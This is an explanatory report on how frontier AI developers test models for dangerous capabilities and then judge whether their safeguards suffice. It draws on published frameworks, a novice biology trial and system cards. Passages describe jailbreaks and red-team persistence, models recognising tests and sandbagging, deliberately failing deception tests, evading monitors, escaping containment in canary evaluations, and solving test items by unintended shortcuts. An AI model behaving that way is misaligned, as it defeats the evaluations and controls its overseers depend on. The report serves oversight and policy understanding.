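# Two-stage risk assessment of frontier AI models: testing dangerous capabilities, then testing the safeguards

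## What are the two stages, and why are they kept apart?

A frontier AI framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will find and manage the most severe risks those models could create. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under a typical framework, the developer assesses a new model in two stages. It first tests whether the model is capable of causing severe harm or helping someone cause it. If it is, or if the developer cannot rule this out, the developer then judges whether the safeguards around the model reduce the risk enough for training or release to continue.

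Frameworks cover only a small part of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists four features of a risk that belongs in one: the model adds to the danger already posed by search engines and other existing tools; the harm would be very large; there is a credible path to it; and it would happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. Developers have no common figure for "very large". The Forum uses tens of billions of dollars in damage, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

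In practice, assessments focus mainly on three kinds of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. This last category includes models that pursue aims their developers never intended and models that automate AI research faster than anyone can oversee it. Every member of the Forum covered at least two of the three in mid-2025. The methods for assessing autonomous behaviour are less settled because, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, it has no history that analysts can study.

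### One model through both stages

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the two stages as a sequence. In the capability assessment, an internal team checks whether the model has crossed any capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer applies those safeguards and begins the mitigation assessment, which checks whether they work and whether the residual risk (the risk left once they are in place) is acceptable for further training or deployment. "Safeguard" here means any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering, monitoring, limiting who has access, or protecting the model's files from theft.

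The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published frameworks include slight variations on the same case, a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. In OpenAI's version, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

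The developer starts from a threat model, a description of who could cause the harm, by which steps, and where the model would help. Suppose the biologists it consults think that novices can easily find written instructions but fail in the laboratory, where experiments go wrong for reasons no manual mentions. The developer then tests whether the model can make up for novices' lack of laboratory skill. It uses a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. They want to measure uplift, which is how much better novices do with the model than with the other tools they could use.

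The developer can rule out the danger and end the assessment after the first stage only if capability tests clearly show that the model is below the threshold. A lack of such evidence doesn't show that the model is above the threshold, so some results are inconclusive. If a model can overcome every bottleneck that experts have identified, developers may add safeguards as a precaution or run more demanding tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

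Suppose the model turns out to be good at coaching the novice through laboratory work. The public will use a different version from the one that showed this, in a product that refuses questions about dangerous pathogens, with filters that block suspicious exchanges and staff who close the accounts of people who keep trying. The mitigation assessment tests what the novice can still get from that product. Red teams, testers who deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, act as the novice. They rephrase refused questions, keep pressing over a long conversation, and open new accounts after a ban. The developer treats whatever they obtain as evidence of the residual risk and has to decide whether that risk is small enough.

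An assessment's result applies only to one way of deploying the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Meta rates a model's risk in the setting it proposes, which may be closed use, a limited release or publication of the weights (the numerical parameters, which anyone could then copy and alter). The same model could pass the assessment as a monitored service but fail it if the weights were available to download. Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, is a separate setting with different users and risks.

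Real frameworks are less uniform than this outline. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that only some frameworks required a second assessment of overall risk, while others prescribed a set of safeguards for each threshold. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still describes the same core elements of thresholds, tests against them, and additional safeguards for models that have reached a threshold and could otherwise enable serious harm.

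### Why developers ask the questions separately

A model with refusal training will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge whether or not it has the knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such training masks abilities that even people with few resources could unlock through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or basic fine-tuning (further training). A developer that tested only the finished product could mistake the model's refusals for a lack of knowledge.

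Safeguards can also fail if someone steals the model's weights, because the filters and account bans stay on the developer's servers. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tied the level of security to the model's risk before mitigation. Even a developer with excellent filters therefore has to know what the model can do without them. Refusal training stays with the stolen weights, but it may not offer much protection. The Frontier Model Forum reports that adversarial testing often shows that this training has changed the model's behaviour only superficially and left the harmful ability accessible.

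Testing capabilities first can also save unnecessary work. Serious testing of safeguards takes expert red teams and a lot of time, and the safeguards themselves burden honest users, because the biology that helps someone make a weapon also helps someone look for a drug. A developer that knows its model gives poor help with laboratory work can avoid most of this work and burden. The Frontier Model Forum calls the arrangement "if-then" and argues that it prevents both premature spending on safeguards and delay once a model comes near a threshold. Delay is the greater worry because good safeguards take time to build, so OpenAI promised in 2025 to start work on them as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding.

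Keeping the questions apart also lets a developer use a different baseline for each. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose, so it shrinks as those become more dangerous. In mid-2025 OpenAI measured biological capability against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline, so neither company's model could fall back below a threshold merely because rivals had caught up. But either company could reconsider its safeguard requirements if a competitor went ahead with an equally capable model and weaker protections, provided it stayed more cautious than that competitor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that marginal reasoning is vulnerable to "risk creep", in which several developers each add a risk too small to count and the additions compound.

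### How the pair took shape, 2023 to 2025

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. Anthropic was the first large developer to act on it, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, *Responsible Capability Scaling*). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later and gave the general aim of keeping protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities. METR wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue.

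Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Its chief executive summarised the rule in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. His summary links capabilities to safeguards but does not explain how anyone would establish that the safeguards worked.

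Under its December 2023 beta framework, OpenAI would rate a model from "low" to "critical" twice in each area of risk, running the same tests on a version without mitigations and a version with them. It could deploy the model only if the rating with mitigations was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or lower. In a hypothetical scorecard, a model that could write as persuasively as a typical human author ("medium") was only as persuasive as a low-quality article ("low") once mitigations were applied.

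This method is tidy, but it misses safeguards outside the model. The same document named restricting access to trusted users as a mitigation that might lower a rating, yet tests run on the model itself would not detect that restriction. The method is also a poor test against determined attackers, because a model's refusal to answer a fixed list of questions is weak evidence that it would refuse someone who keeps rewording them.

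At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. METR counts four more signatories since then. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that October. The company repeated its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, and it split its safety argument between two internal documents. The developer argues in a Capability Report that the model has or has not reached a threshold, and in a Safeguards Report that the protections are good enough.

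OpenAI took up the same pair in April 2025 and acknowledged the likeness, in a footnote saying that its adoption of the reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". The old scorecard became the Capabilities Report, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, and the Safeguards Report was the newer piece. In the change log OpenAI called its earlier practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". From then on it would list the plausible routes to harm in a given deployment, match safeguards to each route, and decide for every safeguard how to measure it and how well it had to perform. (Anthropic itself gave up the two reports in 2026 for a single risk report.)

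### "It cannot" and "the safeguards prevent it"

OpenAI said it made the revision because it would soon need a different argument for safety. Until then, it wrote, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, but soon it would have to rely on safeguards. Either argument can be the main part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

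The argument that "the model cannot do it" rests on the capability assessment. When the evidence is good, this argument is much easier for a developer to defend than one based on safeguards, because it doesn't depend on who the users are or whether the filters hold. If novices still fail at lab work with help from a helpful-only model, they will also fail with a stolen copy. The argument fails if the testers missed something the model could do. It also becomes less reliable over time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after release. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

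The argument that safeguards prevent harm rests on the mitigation assessment and assumes that the model is, or might be, dangerous. For biological risks, OpenAI lists three claims that could support this argument, alone or together: users cannot elicit the dangerous capability, monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access will not misuse it. Each claim depends on how the company runs its service. If it later lets customers fine-tune the model, or releases the weights, the old Safeguards Report may no longer apply.

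The two stages also tend to produce different mistakes. Assessors independent of the developer sometimes review the reasoning from test results to safety conclusions, and the Frontier Model Forum lists errors they find. One error, always tempting in the first stage, is to conclude that a model cannot do something because there is no evidence that it can. Another, in the second stage, is to be overconfident about adversaries' limits when a simple trick might get past the safeguards.

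The arguments don't match the stages perfectly, because the second stage can also rely on capability tests. A model might cause harm without any malicious user, and OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that could answer this danger. The evidence for that claim is a capability test. So a developer may have to admit that its model could help a skilled hacker, and still rely in its Safeguards Report on tests showing that the model could not carry out the attack alone.

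## How does a developer decide whether a model has reached a dangerous capability?

Developers first do a quick check of whether a new model differs enough from earlier ones to need a full capability assessment. If it does, they test it against their threat models and judge from the results whether it is safely below the threshold. Anthropic gave the fullest written account of these steps in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until the company replaced it in February 2026.

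### Which models get the full assessment

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through one. One trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more training computation. A new model meets this threshold if it does as well on science and coding tests as the old model would have done with four times the training computation. The other trigger was the passing of six months, in which people would have found better ways to fine-tune, prompt and equip a model. Anthropic used elapsed time because it couldn't measure how much those methods had improved. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Any other model needed no further testing.

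Anthropic compared each new model with the last fully assessed model rather than the last release, so it couldn't avoid an assessment by releasing many small upgrades. But the fourfold rule relied on automated tests, and Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question. A model can also gain an ability that such tests don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of new kinds of input or output that could help with laboratory work, and says these may call for a thorough assessment even if the model's general scores are below the frontier.

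The Forum reports that some developers use a cruder filter. They do not assess models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the models specialise in a worrying area, such as biological sequences. OpenAI may also have to reassess an existing model when it changes how the model is deployed, such as by publishing the weights.

When to test depends on the threat. A novice can't misuse a model before getting access to it, so the developer can test for that danger close to release. But a model could do harm during training if it acts autonomously, deceives its testers, or is stolen by a capable state. The Forum recommends testing earlier for these dangers, though it notes that assessing a partly trained model is technically difficult.

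### What Anthropic had to show

In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless outsiders made surprising advances in improving it after training. The case had four parts.

The assessment started with threat model mapping. Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it had identified the most likely and most damaging combinations of attacker, route, bottleneck and harm, and that it had not left out any threat model carrying substantial risk. Every later step depends on this mapping because it determines what to test. If novices fail mainly because they can't obtain materials, a test of how well the model coaches them in the laboratory doesn't measure whether it helps with their main obstacle.

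Anthropic then ran the evaluations. Low scores alone were not enough to show that the model lacked a dangerous capability. Anthropic also had to explain the scores and check during testing that they were caused by the model's own limits rather than a fault in the test. For example, if a model fails a hacking exercise because its software tools crashed, the result doesn't measure its skill.

Anthropic had to show that its researchers, with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, couldn't elicit sufficiently useful results from the model. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

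Finally, the team forecast how much the results would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next round of tests. Anthropic admitted that these forecasts were informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them.

Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month of the trigger. If it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, strengthen the safeguards, and test whether the model was also near the next one up. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the danger.

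For automated AI research, Anthropic used a simpler preliminary test. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company would treat it as below both of its AI research thresholds, without having to test for something as vague as the ability to replace a junior researcher. A model that could do those tasks would still need the harder test.

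### OpenAI's faster routine

OpenAI designed its 2025 procedure for more frequent releases. It runs a set of automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous capability. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

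The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as expert red teaming, a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. Further evidence can change the answer within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it.

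The companies place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic needed a positive argument that its model was below the threshold. OpenAI's advisers may end the assessment if the automated scores stay under the indicative thresholds, so the result depends heavily on whether OpenAI set those thresholds well, which it checks through deep dives. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework.

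### From question sets to simulated attacks

The Frontier Model Forum sorts capability assessments into three types, which differ greatly in cost and in what a developer can conclude from them.

A relative assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and takes a few days. LAB-Bench, for example, has practical tasks from biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests knowledge close to what an attacker might want. If the new model scores consistently lower than an older one that was safe without special safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. A higher score doesn't show that the new model is dangerous, because the model may still be far from the threshold and benchmark questions are often only loosely connected to real harm. Any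 mistake in the earlier assessment also carries over to the new one.

A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a skill that experts think attackers lack. The developer might ask the model to troubleshoot virology experiments, some shown in images, and compare its answers with those of specialists. The cut-off is often expert performance. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert, the developer takes this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks.

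The weakness of this method is that the developer may choose the wrong bottleneck to test. A model may fail at inventing new biological threats and still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical detail, and reach a dangerous capability that neither model has alone.

A threat simulation rehearses a large part of the attack. Biology novices try to carry out a sequence of laboratory steps, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources, or a model tries to break into a test network by itself from start to finish. This is the most direct evidence because the developer doesn't have to guess which skill matters. But a simulation still differs from a real attack, because researchers must use harmless substitutes for legal and safety reasons, and the organisers provide a laboratory, materials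 and a clearly stated goal, which a real attacker would have to supply themselves. These studies are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them occasionally to measure the general level of risk, rather than for every release.

Developers often start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if they need more evidence. A model well behind the frontier may need only the benchmarks. None of these methods establishes how much help is too much, which the Forum calls one of the hardest parts of the job. The published thresholds don't settle it either. Anthropic wrote of "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds but gave no number.

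### Refusals off, with room to spare

Developers run dangerous-capability tests on a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained not to refuse requests, because refusals could hide what the model can do. OpenAI runs this version at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it should also fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

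How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker in the threat model. A poorly funded group will use free tools and known jailbreaks, whereas a state can pay for its own training. Testers who try less hard than the attacker would will underestimate the danger. The Forum therefore advises them to work with the staff who trained the model, who know best how to get good results from it. It also advises them to separate easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt, from real limits of the model.

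Because elicitation keeps improving after release, Anthropic wanted a model to be far enough below its thresholds that nobody could push it over them in the months after testing, whether through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or with stolen weights. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before stronger safeguards were in place. The Forum suggests addressing the same problem by giving test results an expiry date.

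Nobody has a good method for choosing the size of the margin. Anthropic conceded that estimating future improvements was "very difficult given the state of research today". With a wide margin, a developer will sometimes burden users with safeguards for a harmless model, but a new prompting technique may improve a model's performance by more than a narrow margin allows.

### What a run of failures can rule out

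A model that can do a dangerous task may still fail it 20 times in a row by chance. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^20, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.14. So after 20 failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 attempts without a success.

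A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 attempts more than a third of the time. Whether a 5% rate matters depends on the attack. A hacker who can run the model repeatedly and immediately tell when it has worked would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Someone who needs weeks in a laboratory for each attempt can't rely on repetition in the same way.

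The 14% figure accounts only for chance in an otherwise sound test, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers used the same poor prompt all 20 times, they measured only how the model does with that prompt, and another thousand attempts wouldn't correct the mistake. More attempts also wouldn't help if the task is a bad substitute for the real attack.

Testers can also mislead themselves by deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. To avoid this, some developers write down their methods and scoring rules beforehand. The Forum supports this practice but cautions that testers often discover a flaw in a new test only when they run it.

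### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

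The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the ordinary internet alone and 77 to use it along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content, were off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

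Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. On this measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, AI gave no detectable help.

With nine successes in total, the result is compatible with very different effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

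The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. (The upper end of the interval matches the earlier one by coincidence.) People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. But the researchers decided on the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

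The trial makes a very large uplift unlikely for novices and models like those tested. It can't rule out a doubling, and no framework specifies whether a doubling would be "significant" help. A defender of the models can add that the study was easier in some ways than a real attempt, because it supplied the laboratory, left out the acquisition of materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require anyone to join the steps into one project.

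The trial could also have missed a danger for other reasons. Four hours of training didn't make the participants skilled AI users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which is evidence against low use as the explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, though newer models and specialised biology tools may make fewer of these errors.

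The trial's date matters most, because it ran from June to August 2025 and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. The researchers warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is better evidence about the limits of question-based tests, since models that beat experts on written biology questions gave novices only modest help in the lab. A developer that relied on the questions alone would probably have overestimated the danger in 2025. High benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, though low scores may still help rule danger out.

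### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top, so it can no longer measure how much better one is than another. Developers also can't use it to rule out a dangerous capability, because passing every test gives no evidence of a limit to a model's abilities. They usually respond by making the tests harder, but models have improved faster than developers can write new tests.

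A developer's tests can stop being able to rule out a dangerous capability, as happened to Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger thezvi, reported from the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests) that the model had saturated the company's cyber tests. The formal tests also could no longer rule out that the model had reached the higher threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff. In the second part of his review, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that the process was breaking down. Staff who use a model every day know things that no benchmark measures, but his worry is reasonable because they also work for the company that wants to release it.

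When a test is saturated, a developer can compare the model with a stronger one instead, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of its most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This approach saves work, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, accepted the conclusion but regretted that Anthropic had skipped some manual tests because of it. He also warned that the comparison proves very little if a developer holds back one model as too dangerous and then approves another because it is weaker, though he didn't think this had happened with Opus 4.8.

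The most capable models can't be compared with a stronger one, so Anthropic has turned to exercises with experts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of specialists had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific plans with the model's help. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Anthropic judged that the model remained below the threshold for novel biological weapons. Thezvi agreed, but asked what number would have led to the opposite conclusion.

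The answer also depends on how the developer words the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic changed its test for novel weapons in spring 2026. The old test was whether a model could significantly help attackers, and the new one was whether it could substitute for scarce human expertise. He considered this a weaker policy, because a model could help a great deal without replacing a leading virologist. The new wording mattered by September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model below the threshold because its weaknesses limited its ability to substitute for such expertise.

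To assess a model's ability to do AI research, Anthropic now looks at its own productivity as well as test results. When it released Opus 5.5, it reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Measuring productivity avoids the problem of saturation, but others can interpret the same kind of evidence differently. When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, thezvi objected, citing METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

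### Models that recognise a test

Developers running a capability test assume that the model tries as hard as it would in real use. That assumption is doubtful if the model can tell that it is being tested. Developers check its written reasoning for signs that it can, such as remarks that the situation looks artificial. Anthropic found significantly more of these remarks from Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, than from earlier models. It had also found an increase with Opus 4.8, although, as thezvi noted, one of its measuring tools indicated the opposite and Anthropic thought the tool was wrong.

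Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. A model that suspects a test may still perform as well as it can, so recognition makes the score wrong only if it changes how the model behaves.

Developers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it could. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to investigate any unexpectedly low score, compare the results of different methods, and check whether the model failed, refused or held back. OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities that need more research. Under its framework, the remedy is either to find a way to elicit the model's real performance or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have done. Assuming an upper limit is safer, but the limit is hard to set because the developer has to estimate the ability that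 the test failed to measure.

Scores can also be too high. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked these shortcuts and reran the problems, the model still got 8 of them right. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too high would lead to safeguards the model didn't need, which is a less serious error than missing a dangerous ability.

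Tests of deception are the most exposed to this problem. Opus 4.8 failed Anthropic's tests of whether it could carry out underhanded tasks, but thezvi observed that a properly underhanded model would also fail them, on purpose, which makes the result less reassuring than it would normally be.

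## How does a developer decide whether its safeguards are enough?

In the second stage, the developer assesses the product that people will use, with all its safeguards in place. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to keep checking them after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify deployment.

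The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the main kinds of safeguard. A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with classifiers, or restrict who can access the model and which tools it can use. It can also help outsiders defend themselves, for example by supporting companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

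Filtering information on pathogens out of the training data also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may still work out the missing information from harmless facts. Refusal training can fail against a determined user, and making it stricter leads the model to refuse ordinary medical questions. Because each safeguard has weaknesses, developers combine several, and the second stage must test how well the combination works.

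### Anthropic's seven criteria for deployment

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could significantly help novices make weapons had to meet two AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards. The Deployment Standard covered misuse of the product, and the Security Standard covered theft of the model's weights. To meet the Deployment Standard, the company had to satisfy seven criteria for showing that its protections would withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

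Anthropic first had to argue convincingly that it had mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse of the product. It had to build defences in layers, so that a later layer could catch what an earlier one missed. It then had to show through red teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that made them far more able to cause a catastrophe than they would be with other available tools.

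The company also had to show that, after release, it would find and repair any breach before the breach could meaningfully help an attacker. For monitoring, it had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk, and set up regular reviews.

The last two criteria covered special arrangements. If Anthropic gave trusted users a version with weaker safeguards, it needed rules for choosing those users and other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, that provided the same assurance as the full safeguards. If a partner ran the model on its own systems, Anthropic had to document how the model would meet the other criteria there.

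The red-teaming criterion allowed for some failures. A tester who got one dangerous answer had not necessarily shown that attackers could get such answers "consistently", or that the answer would help them "greatly". Anthropic set no minimum number of testing hours and no pass mark, because the right mark would depend on how good its monitoring was and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for an hour is less dangerous than one that works for months. But it meant that nobody outside the company could say in advance which result would count as a failure.

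If Anthropic couldn't show that it met the standards, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. If it could, it still had to confirm that the model was far enough below the next capability threshold, and to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

### Why theft needs a separate assessment

Red teaming tests a service that the developer controls, so its results don't apply to a stolen copy of the model, which runs without the developer's filters and account bans. Anthropic acknowledged that its red-teaming tests might be impossible to pass if it released the model's weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

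Theft is also permanent, because a developer can't take back a copied file. A record of repairing filters within a day is therefore no evidence of protection against theft. The weights also exist long before there is a product to test. Anthropic therefore made the Security Standard a condition for further training. If it couldn't meet the standard for one model, it would pause training of any other model that was at least as capable. It could resume training once it met the Security Standard, even if the Deployment Standard wasn't yet in place.

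The Security Standard had four criteria. Anthropic had to work out who might try to steal the weights and how, and keep that analysis up to date. It had to follow established security frameworks, with strong access controls, a protected software supply chain, and active monitoring for intruders. It had to plan audits, including independent tests by expert red teamers. As with deployment, it also had to document how models on a partner's systems would meet the same criteria.

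The standard covered criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and states that attack many targets at once. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic excluded the strongest outside attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning holds only if those attackers keep the model to themselves, because a state with its own weapons scientists might learn little from the model but could pass it on to people who would learn a lot.

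Security criteria also tend to measure effort more than results. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and related work, but this figure doesn't measure how likely a theft is. The independent attack tests are more direct evidence because they show whether skilled people can break in.

### OpenAI's separate cases

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safeguards Report recorded how well each safeguard blocked the route to harm it was meant for, how much risk remained, and any limitations in the evidence.

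The Safety Advisory Group, which also judges capabilities, could then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. To recommend deployment, it had to be confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

OpenAI distinguished between harm by malicious users and harm by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The same filter may be useful against one danger and nearly useless against the other. For each danger, OpenAI listed claims that could support a case for safety and gave examples of evidence:

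| Danger | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | Users can't elicit the dangerous capability | Red teamers' success for the resources they spend; jailbreaks found in earlier deployments |
| Malicious users | Monitoring stops misuse in time | Detection rates; reviewers' response times; time taken to fix a known jailbreak |
| Malicious users | People with access won't misuse it | Gradual release to wider groups, with checks for abuse |
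| Misaligned model | The model can't cause the harm autonomously | Capability tests on long tasks without human direction |
| Misaligned model | The model's values keep it from causing harm | Test situations meant to provoke harmful actions; records of past use |
| Misaligned model | The model follows instructions that exclude harm | Large-scale use or tests in realistic settings |
| Misaligned model | Oversight catches harmful actions | Attempts to evade the monitors, using a model trained to misbehave or a person imitating one |
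| Misaligned model | The system's design prevents harmful actions | Attacks on the containment; tests of whether the model can escape easier versions of it |

The last row includes what OpenAI calls "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past a weaker version of OpenAI's security controls. If the model fails, OpenAI has some reason to trust the real controls, and if it succeeds, OpenAI has a warning before those controls are at risk.

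The separate section on security mostly listed required practices, such as layered defences, strict access limits, staff on call day and night, and outside audits. Like Anthropic's standard, it set no target for the probability of theft.

OpenAI's approach was more flexible than Anthropic's. Anthropic had to meet all seven deployment criteria, whereas OpenAI could address each route to harm with one or more claims. For a small release, for example, it could rely mainly on selecting users carefully. This suits a company with many kinds of product, but the outcome depends more on the judgement of whoever chooses the claims and sets the pass marks. OpenAI also had to address only the "plausible known" routes, so the report would not cover an attack that nobody had thought of.

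### What the tests measure

The most obvious measure of a filter is recall, the share of harmful requests that it catches. Developers could raise recall to 100% by blocking everything, so they also have to count the harmless requests that the filter blocks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, systems with high recall often refuse harmless requests and slow down the service.

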